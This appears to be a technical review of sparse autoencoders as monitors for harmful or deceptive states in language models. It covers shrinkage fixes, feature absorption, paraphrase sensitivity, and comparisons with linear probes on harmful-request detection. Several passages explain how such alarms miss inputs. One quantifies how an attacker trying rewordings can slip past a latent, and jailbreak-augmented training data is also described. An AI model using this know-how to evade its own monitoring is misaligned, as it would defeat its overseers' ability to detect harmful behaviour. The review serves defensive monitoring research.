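To correct shrinkage, Wright and Sharkey started with a trained L1 SAE. They gave each latent a scaling factor, froze the encoder, and trained the factors and the decoder on reconstruction error alone. When they trained the encoder as well, many more latents became active.

This resembles the relaxed lasso with no second-stage penalty, but the relaxed lasso refits each input separately, while a latent's scaling factor is the same for all inputs. Soft thresholding subtracts the same amount, λ, from every strength above λ, and a single factor cannot undo that. With λ = 0.2, strengths of 1.0 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.1. If both strengths are equally common, the best factor is 1.28, which gives 1.02 and 0.13.

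Fine-tuning reduced the reconstruction error by 9% on average. Replacing a model's activations with reconstructions raises its perplexity, meaning it predicts text less well, and fine-tuning reduced that increase by 24%. But rescaling a single latent does not improve an alarm based on it, because the latent still ranks inputs in the same order. The correction only matters when a developer adds several latents together or wants a threshold in meaningful units.

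In the layer that Wright and Sharkey studied most closely, latents that fired more frequently needed larger scaling factors. The penalty might therefore have shrunk a latent for a rare danger less. But they expect regression dilution, which arises in the encoder, to affect rare features most, and this method does not change the encoder.

### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength. The encoder projects the activation onto one direction eᵢ per latent and uses the result twice:

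- gate: gᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ
- magnitude: mᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ eᵢ · (x − b) + a′ᵢ)

The latent equals mᵢ if the gate is positive, and zero otherwise. The scale rᵢ and the two offsets are learned, so the magnitude can be large even when the gate is barely above zero.

The training loss has three parts. The first is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values. These two are not enough, because the gate affects the reconstruction only by switching latents on and off, and the gradient through that switch is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a third part, the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as strengths. They compute it with a frozen copy of the decoder so these shrunken values cannot distort the dictionary. When they let this term change the decoder, performance dropped.

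The L1 penalty thus influences which features are active, while reconstruction error alone sets the scales and offsets of their magnitudes. The relaxed lasso uses the same idea, and neither method can correct a wrong choice of active features.

Gated SAEs had a γ of about 1 on GELU-1L. They needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable reconstruction, but took up to 1.5 times as much compute to train.

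### JumpReLU SAEs

In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own threshold θᵢ. If the encoder's output for that latent is above θᵢ, it passes through unchanged; otherwise the latent is zero. With an ordinary ReLU, a single offset affects both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. Suppose interference can push the projection for an absent feature up to 0.2. An offset of −0.2 removes these false readings, but it also lowers a correct reading of 1.0 to 0.8. A threshold of 0.2 removes them without changing the correct reading.

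Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this design by penalizing L0 directly. L0 gives no usable gradient on a single input, but the average loss over the dataset changes when a threshold moves slightly, because a few inputs have encoder outputs very close to that threshold. The method estimates the gradient of the average loss from these inputs. Training moves the threshold until, on average across them, the extra squared error from switching the latent off equals the penalty λ that this removes.

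For an isolated latent that reads its projection correctly, the threshold settles at √λ, which gives the hard thresholding described earlier. When directions overlap, the best threshold depends on which other latents are active, but each JumpReLU latent uses the same threshold for all inputs.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs. The comparison did not include γ. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such latents would be useless as alarms, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

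### TopK and BatchTopK SAEs

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each token, so its main training loss is just the squared error. Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents by training them to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, only 7% of the latents were dead.

The fixed k is crude, since some tokens presumably involve more features than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the nk largest outputs across a batch of n tokens. In one of their SAEs, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80.

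A deployed monitor can't work this way, because one user's reading would depend on what other users in the batch had written. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest surviving activation in each batch, averaged over many batches. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. It reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, but they did not measure its bias.

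According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK and BatchTopK are both equivalent to minimising squared error under a limit on L0. TopK implicitly sets a separate penalty per active latent for each token, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. Under TopK, a feature of a given strength can therefore fire on a token with few strong features but stay off on a token with many. A shared threshold removes this dependence on the feature's rank within the token, though interference can still change the encoder's output.

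### p-annealing

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, kept the standard encoder and changed the penalty during training. Their penalty is

λ(z₁^p + … + zₘ^p)

Training starts with p = 1, which is the L1 penalty, and later lowers p steadily to 0.2. Lowering p makes the penalty behave more like L0 but creates local minima, so starting with a low p can trap the SAE in a poor solution. The method keeps adjusting λ based on recent latents so that the total penalty doesn't change abruptly as p falls.

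Like SCAD and MCP, the final penalty rises more slowly for strong latents, although its slope never reaches zero. In the lasso form used earlier, with λ = 0.2 and p = 0.2, an isolated feature of strength 1.0 is estimated at 0.96, compared with 0.80 under L1. The bias is smaller, but an ideal encoder would set features weaker than about 0.6 to zero, a much higher cutoff than under L1 at the same λ.

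Karvonen and colleagues tested it on small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The table compares the redesigns.

| Design | Closest classical method | Evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without the penalty | Relaxed lasso | Norm ratio rose from 0.84–0.89 to 0.92–0.98 in five layers of Pythia 70M |
| Gated | Relaxed lasso | γ about 1 on GELU-1L, and similar to p-annealing on the game models |
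| JumpReLU | Hard thresholding | Tests covered reconstruction, not bias |
| TopK | L0 limit for each input | Refitting did not raise strengths on average |
| BatchTopK | L0 limit shared across inputs | Tests covered reconstruction, not bias |
| p-annealing | SCAD and MCP | γ about 0.98 on chess and 0.80 on Othello |

### How much the corrections achieve

The missing measurements for JumpReLU and BatchTopK matter less than they might seem to, because γ should approach 1 in both designs once training has converged. In these SAEs, as in Gated and TopK SAEs, training can multiply all the latents by a common factor without changing which ones are active or increasing any penalty, so gradient descent would do this if it reduced the error. The value of about 0.80 for Gated SAEs on Othello is therefore odd and suggests unfinished training or test data unlike the training data.

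Readings with an average bias of zero can still be wrong at particular strengths. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, adjusting JumpReLU readings with a suitable curve reduces the reconstruction error that remains after the best common rescaling.

Wrong feature strengths are the smaller part of the damage an L1 penalty does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap between L1 and Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues likewise found that refitting closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK SAEs. The rest of each gap presumably comes from better directions and better choices of which latents to activate. A developer with an old L1 SAE would therefore gain more from training a Gated or TopK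 SAE than from correcting the old one's feature strengths.

### Current releases

Recent public SAEs have mostly dropped the L1 penalty. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, on December 19, 2025. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain, these are JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty of

λ(2/L)(L0 − L)²

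where L is the target number of active latents. A further penalty on latents that fire too often can eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens. Neither penalty depends on how strong a latent is. As written, though, the first one also pushes a token with fewer than L active latents to activate more, which could cause false readings on simple text.

The Qwen team at Alibaba chose TopK, with k set to 50 or 100, for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) uses BatchTopK with a fixed threshold after training. Gated SAEs are now used mainly for comparison, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls them a common baseline.

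Shrinkage from an L1 penalty is therefore mainly a problem in older dictionaries and a few experimental designs, such as Chaudhry and colleagues' adaptive elastic net. A developer who monitors with Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope has little reason to worry about it.

### Extreme activations

Language models produce very large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they examined. An SAE can reconstruct that direction almost perfectly and so score well overall, even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

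Delisle and Tan did not measure γ, but the same weighting would distort it. If 97% of the squared length lay along one direction that the SAE rebuilt exactly, and the SAE shrank everything else by 20%, γ would be 0.995. An L1 penalty would produce roughly this pattern, because subtracting 0.2 from a latent with a value of several hundred barely changes it.

The three measurements are not equally exposed:

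- The norm ratio on Pythia 70M is an average over tokens, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate it. But if the dominant direction is also large on ordinary tokens, it still pushes their ratios toward 1, and the estimate of 7% to 9% shrinkage may be too low.
- The γ values for GELU-1L come from the neurons of a one-layer model, a kind of activation that Delisle and Tan did not test. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the same pattern on Pythia-2.8B, where the distortion is more likely, since the dominant direction held 93% to 96% of the variance in three other Pythia models.
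- Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to length one before encoding it. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall figure on raw activations, but only 1.03 times on scaled ones.

The refitting test is therefore the most trustworthy of the three, and it supports the claim that TopK does not shrink strengths on average.

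Extreme activations also affect the current releases. The same ratio had a median of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen team had filtered extreme activations out of the training data, and when Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the same way, the ratio for Qwen-Scope fell to about 1.03. A monitor built on Qwen-Scope should skip such tokens because its latents were not trained on them, and 0.8% of tokens is far above an acceptable false-positive rate.

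The dominant direction can also mislead a developer who is choosing latents. A TopK SAE can build it from several partly aligned directions whose other components cancel, and many combinations work equally well. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. A developer who chose the top latents in that ranking for a monitor would mostly get latents specific to one training run.

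An L1 penalty helps here because it favours a single well-aligned direction. To represent one unit of strength along the dominant direction, two directions at 45° on either side of it need activations that add up to 1.41, while one aligned direction needs only 1. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK, the share of those top 50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%.

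That gives designers a reason to bring back the L1 penalty, though it may also bring back some shrinkage. Shrinkage could have occurred even though the error stayed nearly constant, since shrinking everything by 5% would raise the unexplained share by only about 0.2 percentage points. A safer option, which Delisle and Tan also tested, is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top latents then had a match, without a penalty that would lower their strengths.

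### Correct strengths on the wrong inputs

None of these measurements tests whether a latent fires on the right inputs. The absorbing dictionary described earlier reconstructs every activation exactly, so its norm ratio and γ are both 1, but its general latent is zero whenever the specific feature is present.

Karvonen and colleagues could check this on real models because the rules of a board game determine which piece stands on which square. For each combination of piece and square, they tried ten thresholds, found the latent that detected it best, and scored that latent with F1. The best SAE averaged 0.48 on chess, although feature strengths there were almost unbiased. On Othello, where the bias was larger, the best SAE had a slightly higher score of 0.52. Linear probes scored 0.98 on chess and 0.99 on Othello.

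Combinations of latents did much better. Karvonen and colleagues collected all the latents that indicated a given piece on a given square with at least 95% precision, and predicted the piece whenever any of them fired. This rule scored 0.85 on chess and 0.95 on Othello. Many latents seem to respond to particular arrangements of pieces, so each is reliable when it fires but misses most positions that contain the piece.

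## How often features fail to fire in language models

In chess and Othello, the board position determines which features are present. Few features of ordinary text can be labeled with that certainty, but those based on spelling can. *A is for Absorption*, the study by Chanin and colleagues that named absorption, therefore tested whether SAEs have reliable latents for a word's first letter.

### The first-letter test

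A token made only of English letters has exactly one first letter, so labelling tokens by first letter needs no human judgement. First letters and words also form a strict hierarchy. Every occurrence of "short" is an occurrence of a word starting with S, so a latent for the word can absorb the feature for the letter.

Gemma-2-2B has learned the first letters of most words, even though it receives each token as a single unit rather than a row of letters. After a few examples, it correctly completes prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2.

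No SAE matched the probes' F1. At a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At a high L0, they missed fewer words but often fired on the wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. F1 for rare letters such as Z was highest at the lowest L0, so no single setting suits every feature.

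One of these latents, number 6510 in a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 is 0.81, which implies a recall of at least 68%. In a prompt listing several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired on that word instead.

The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it supplied about as much of the S direction. To test whether the model used that component, the researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect of less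 than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing it made almost no difference.

### Counting absorbed words

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues first chose the main latents for each letter. They started with one and added another if it raised the F1 of a small classifier by more than 0.03. A letter with separate latents for "L" and "l" therefore counts as harmlessly split rather than absorbed.

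They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was zero. Such a word counts as absorbed if two conditions hold:

- Zeroing one other latent hurts the correct answer more than zeroing any other, by a lead of at least 1.0.
- That latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

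Every SAE they tested had some absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), independent researcher Jakub Dvořák repeated the measurement on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a rate of 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

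The count is deliberately conservative. It leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and zeroing a latent at the word no longer changes anything.

A feature can therefore have a low absorption rate and still have poor recall, and Chanin and colleagues present absorption as only part of the reason for the missed words. Zhang and colleagues study parent features that replace their child features. They treat the failures to fire described here as a separate notion of absorption, so their threshold for λ does not predict the absorption rates.

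### The dispute over the metric

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of SAE tests, replaced the zeroing experiment with a measurement that works at every layer. Let p be the probe's direction, with length one. A latent zᵢ with direction dᵢ contributes zᵢ(dᵢ · p) to the reconstruction's projection onto p. Write M for the total contribution of the main latents and A for that of all other latents with a positive contribution. If M is smaller than the activation's own projection x · p, the word's score is

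A / (A + M)

Otherwise the score is zero. If the main latent contributes 0.6 and the others 0.2, the word's score is 0.25. If the main latent does not fire, the score is 1. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly.

This score covers partial and shared absorption, which together made up most cases in some SAEs. But under the default settings, A includes every positive contribution, however small, so ordinary interference can raise the score. Other papers use stricter versions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts "full absorption" only if all main latents are practically zero and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the projection. Published rates are comparable only when these settings match.

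Nearly all the evidence on absorption comes from spelling, so Dvořák tried both kinds of test on another property, whether a word is capitalized. A version of the projection test that requires one substitute latent to dominate flagged 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The zeroing test flagged 0 of 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 0 of 273 on Gemma-2-9B. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bounds on the true rates are about 0.4% and 1.1%.

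The model's ability does not explain the absorption rates of zero. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalization question correctly 91% of the time, and at the same layer the zeroing test found an absorption rate of 4.5% for spelling. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, which lowered accuracy to about 90%, the rate was still 1.7% to 3.5%. If the rate for capitalization were 1.7%, a sample of 273 tokens would have less than a 1% chance of containing no absorbed tokens.

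The projection test measures where the SAE has put a direction, and the zeroing test measures whether the model relies on one substitute latent to answer a question. Dvořák concludes that the projection test over-reports absorption compared with the zeroing test. Karvonen and colleagues could reply that the zeroing test misses absorption shared among several latents, because it checks for only one substitute. Dvořák suspects that the SAE does spread capitalization over several latents.

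That reply is weaker for the tokens that Dvořák's projection test flagged, because one latent dominated the projection on those tokens. A better reply for them is that a latent can carry the capitalization direction even if the model gets its answer from somewhere else. The evidence is thin either way, because the test flagged about 12 more tokens than it did with random directions.

The zeroing test has a weakness too, because it partly measures how well the model performs the task. As the model's spelling accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, the measured absorption rose from 1.1% to 3.0%, while the projection rate stayed at about 60%.

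An alarm on the main latent misses the token whether or not the model uses the substitute, so a developer should measure recall directly. The dispute matters more when the developer tries to fix the alarm by adding the absorbing latents. A latent that counts as absorbing only because its direction happens to overlap with the concept would mostly add false alarms.

### What Matryoshka SAEs change

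Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents in a fixed order. Five nested groups of latents each had to reconstruct the activation on their own: the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and the full set. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss.

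Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 latents and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent did not fire on "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents would lack the S direction, and the loss would rise. This penalty does not apply when both latents are in the same group, so absorption between them can still lower the loss.

For a language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent that still fired on the name.

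On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The absorption rates come from SAEBench's code, which can count cases where a latent fires weakly as well as cases where it doesn't fire, so a rate of 0.05 does not mean that an alarm would miss 5% of words. Interference affects both designs, so it cannot explain much of the difference.

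Karvonen and colleagues found in SAEBench that absorption worsened as dictionary size increased in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Above an L0 of about 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage over other designs on the benchmark's tests.

The improvement has several costs besides the extra hedging:

- The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.
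- Training took about 50% longer with five nested groups.
- In the tests of *C²R* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs were the only design whose reconstructions made the language model's predictions worse. Bussmann and colleagues found them comparable to other designs on this measure at larger L0.

Matryoshka latents can also differ from one training run to the next. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such SAEs seven times in succession. After each run, they kept the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions and reinitialized the rest. Only 197 of about 65,000 latents were selected after both of the last two runs. The selection was meant to be small, so the other latents may still have been useful, but a developer who retrains an SAE should expect to choose and test its alarm latents again.

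### Similar texts

Most concepts a safety team cares about have no exact labels. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore used each latent's own examples as the standard. They collected 15 short passages on which a latent fired, had a language model write 10 new passages with the same properties, and counted how many of the new passages made the latent fire. They did not give the model a description of the latent, because descriptions are often too broad.

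One study tested 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million. Most scored well, but a clear description does not guarantee recall. Of the 1,347 latents whose behaviour a language model could predict most accurately from a description, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, the researchers asked people to rate 62 that had failed to activate their latents, mixed with genuine and unrelated passages. The raters didn't know which were which. They called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine passages. They rated only one of the failed passages as unrelated.

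Average sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased in all seven SAE designs tested. Within Gemma Scope, sensitivity rose slightly as L0 increased. Absorption would produce both patterns, but the study did not test whether absorption caused them.

High sensitivity on this test does not rule out absorption, because the test measures how reliably a latent fires on the kind of text it already detects. If a latent for dishonesty never fires on forgery, its 15 examples contain no forgery, and passages modelled on them probably won't either. The latent could then score 100% and still miss every forged document.

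### The TopK cutoff

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) measures how often a latent that is active on a short text is also active on a paraphrase of it. The researchers had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, checked by hand that the meaning was preserved, and averaged GPT-2's layer-8 activations over the tokens of each text. "Rare" latents in this study are those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

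The experiment used TopK SAEs trained with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Dictionary size had little effect on the sensitivity of rare latents, which averaged between 0.570 and 0.589. The value of k had a much larger effect. For each k, the table gives the average sensitivity over the three sizes, and the share of texts on which the last latent selected was less than 0.01 above the first one rejected.

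| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Meanwhile, the reconstruction error in the largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89, so a developer who chose k to minimize this error would get the least reliable rare latents.

The near ties may explain this. Suppose k is 128, the monitored latent ranks 128th with a score of 1.02, and the next latent scores 1.00. A paraphrase lowers the first score to 1.01 and raises the second to 1.03. The monitored latent's score has fallen by only 1%, but it is no longer in the top 128, so its output drops from 1.02 to zero. As k rises, the cutoff moves down into a range where many latents have similar scores, so small changes can reorder them.

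The data fit this account. Huang and colleagues sorted active latents into eight groups by distance from the cutoff. Paraphrasing the input turned off 94.1% of latents in the nearest group and 0.6% in the farthest. Distance from the cutoff predicted which latents would turn off, with an AUROC of 0.73 at layer 8 and 0.75 to 0.85 at six other layers.

Features can still fail to fire in SAEs with learned thresholds. In a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B, 61.8% of the readings closest to their thresholds vanished, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

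Part of the decline with k probably occurs because the measure counts only latents that are active on the original text, and a larger k includes weaker ones. For example, the latent ranked 100th is zero at k = 32 and isn't counted, but at k = 128 it is counted and is among the most likely to drop out. Strong activations may be just as reliable at the larger k, and an alarm with a threshold well above the cutoff would ignore the weak ones.

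Moderately common latents lose sensitivity as well as rare ones. When Huang and colleagues raised dictionary size and k together, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents and from 0.683 to 0.617 for those that fire on 5% to 50% of activations. Only the most common latents stayed above 0.95, and the largest SAE had just 24 of them.

### Repairing the order

Huang and colleagues' repair adds a term to the training loss. For each latent active on the original text, let a be its score on the paraphrase, and let B be a smooth average of the scores of the eight latents just below the paraphrase's cutoff. The penalty is proportional to

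max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

It is zero once the latent beats those competitors by 0.01. On 856 texts not used to choose the method or its settings, the sensitivity of rare latents rose 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cutoff on every text, quadrupled the error and lowered sensitivity.

The gain did not carry over well to other models. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.93, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma-2-9B.

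False alarms are a bigger concern. In a separate check on GPT-2, the repair raised firing on the true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised firing on paraphrases of unrelated texts from 45.2% to 50.7%. Firing therefore rose almost as much where the latent should probably not have fired. Even the original 45% is surprisingly high for latents classed as rare. This may be because activations were averaged over tokens, which mixes everything in a text into one activation. Few monitors would read activations that way.

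A simpler option for a developer with a trained TopK SAE is to compare the encoder's score with a threshold before the selection step. In the example above, an alarm set at 0.9 would then go off on both versions of the text. But bypassing the selection step also lets weak interference reach the alarm, so the developer would have to remeasure false positives on harmless text.

### What this means for alarms on rare states

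A paraphrase can keep a text's meaning but remove what a latent tracks. A perfect latent for words starting with S should stop firing when "short" becomes "brief". In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, "transcends language" becomes "surpasses language barriers", and a latent for the word "transcends" should also stop firing. They accept that some latents may encode wording or syntax, so a sensitivity of 0.5 does not mean that the SAE lost half of the concepts. That sensitivity is still a problem for a developer who has labelled such a latent "deception", because the alarm then depends on wording.

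Neither study covers the rarest latents. Huang and colleagues' sensitivity averages exclude latents that fired on less than 0.5% of activations, which were about three quarters of the live latents in their main SAE. Tian and colleagues required each latent to have 15 examples in two million tokens and also dropped latents that did not fire reliably on shortened passages. Together, these criteria excluded 79% of the latents in their largest SAEs. Among the latents they kept, sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency. It is unknown whether that holds for a state found in one exchange in 100,000, and an SAE may have no latent for such a state.

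A per-text failure rate may be too pessimistic for ordinary use, since a latent has many chances to fire in a long exchange. But an attacker can try many rewordings of a harmful request. If a latent fires on 90% of rewordings and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one on which it doesn't fire.

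## Feature detectors and linear probes on harmful requests

Researchers can compare latents with linear probes by counting the errors each makes on the same labelled set of harmful and harmless requests. The probe usually makes fewer errors, but shrinkage and absorption explain less of the gap than one might expect.

### Harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful latents should learn few accidental patterns from its training data.

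The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make both classes harder to classify, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training) to harmful requests, and placed harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks such as counting its words. The shifted test set drew on other sources, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 shifted examples.

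A dense probe, meaning a linear probe that uses every entry of the activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Detectors that combined about 20 latents ranked familiar prompts almost perfectly but did clearly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

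Using only a few latents explains only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which include every active latent, and these probes still had a lower AUROC than probes on the original activations. The table shows the differences.

| SAE | Training set | Test set of the same kind | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
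| Gemma Scope, trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions keep almost all the information a probe needs for familiar prompts but lose some of what it needs for unfamiliar ones. On the shifted set, the share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises from about 0.1% to 4% or 5%.

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the poor results of sparse detectors:

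- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAE may not have learned its parts cleanly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the real signal, so a sparse detector has no reason to prefer the real signal.

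They suspect a mixture of causes. The most direct evidence for missing directions is that probes perform worse on reconstructions, because a probe on a reconstruction can give the dictionary's directions any weights.

The test was too small to show whether the dense probe would work well as a monitor for rare harmful requests. Even if the probe raised no false alarms on 3,850 harmless examples, that would only show that its false-positive rate was below about 0.08%.

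Linear probes do not always transfer this well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested how well sparse autoencoder latents and linear probes could detect from Gemma 2's activations whether a question is answerable. On the dataset used for training, the best single latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. For example, the probe did badly on questions about celebrities, while a few latents did fairly well. For some datasets where the chosen latents failed, the dictionary contained others that worked, but a search on the training data did not find them.

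### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Testing whether SAEs make better detectors requires more than one task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, including toxic text, spam, grammar and the sport an athlete plays. They read activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE classifiers, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared these with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations.

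The researchers imitated a developer who picks whichever method does best on validation data, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE classifiers added. They measured the benefit of having the SAEs as the change in test AUROC. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favoured the SAEs. Because this procedure needs reliable validation data, they compared an SAE classifier directly with a linear probe when the data were mislabelled or shifted.

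| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | Worse on average |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks, 300 test examples each | Often worse |

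One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The latent fired less on the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English, and it didn't fire at all in French, so an alarm based on it would miss the French phrase at any threshold.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the DeepMind team's last explanation, that accidental patterns caused the failures on shifted data. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance to the task and then removed the least relevant. This raised AUROC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two of three tasks, but the original drop was much larger. Most of the drop therefore came from relevant latents that did not respond to the shifted text.

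### Why Anthropic found an advantage

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, is more favourable to SAEs. They trained classifiers on the latents of an 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. The training prompts were synthetic, and the SAEs' training data included extra biology text.

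The results depended mainly on pooling over tokens, which meant taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt rather than its value at the last token. With pooling, classifiers on latents outperformed classifiers on activations on every synthetic dataset. On a dataset of human prompts, using the last token worked better, and for Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers on activations did slightly better than classifiers on latents.

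The classifier on latents had its largest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of letters and digits. Its AUROC on these prompts was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on activations.

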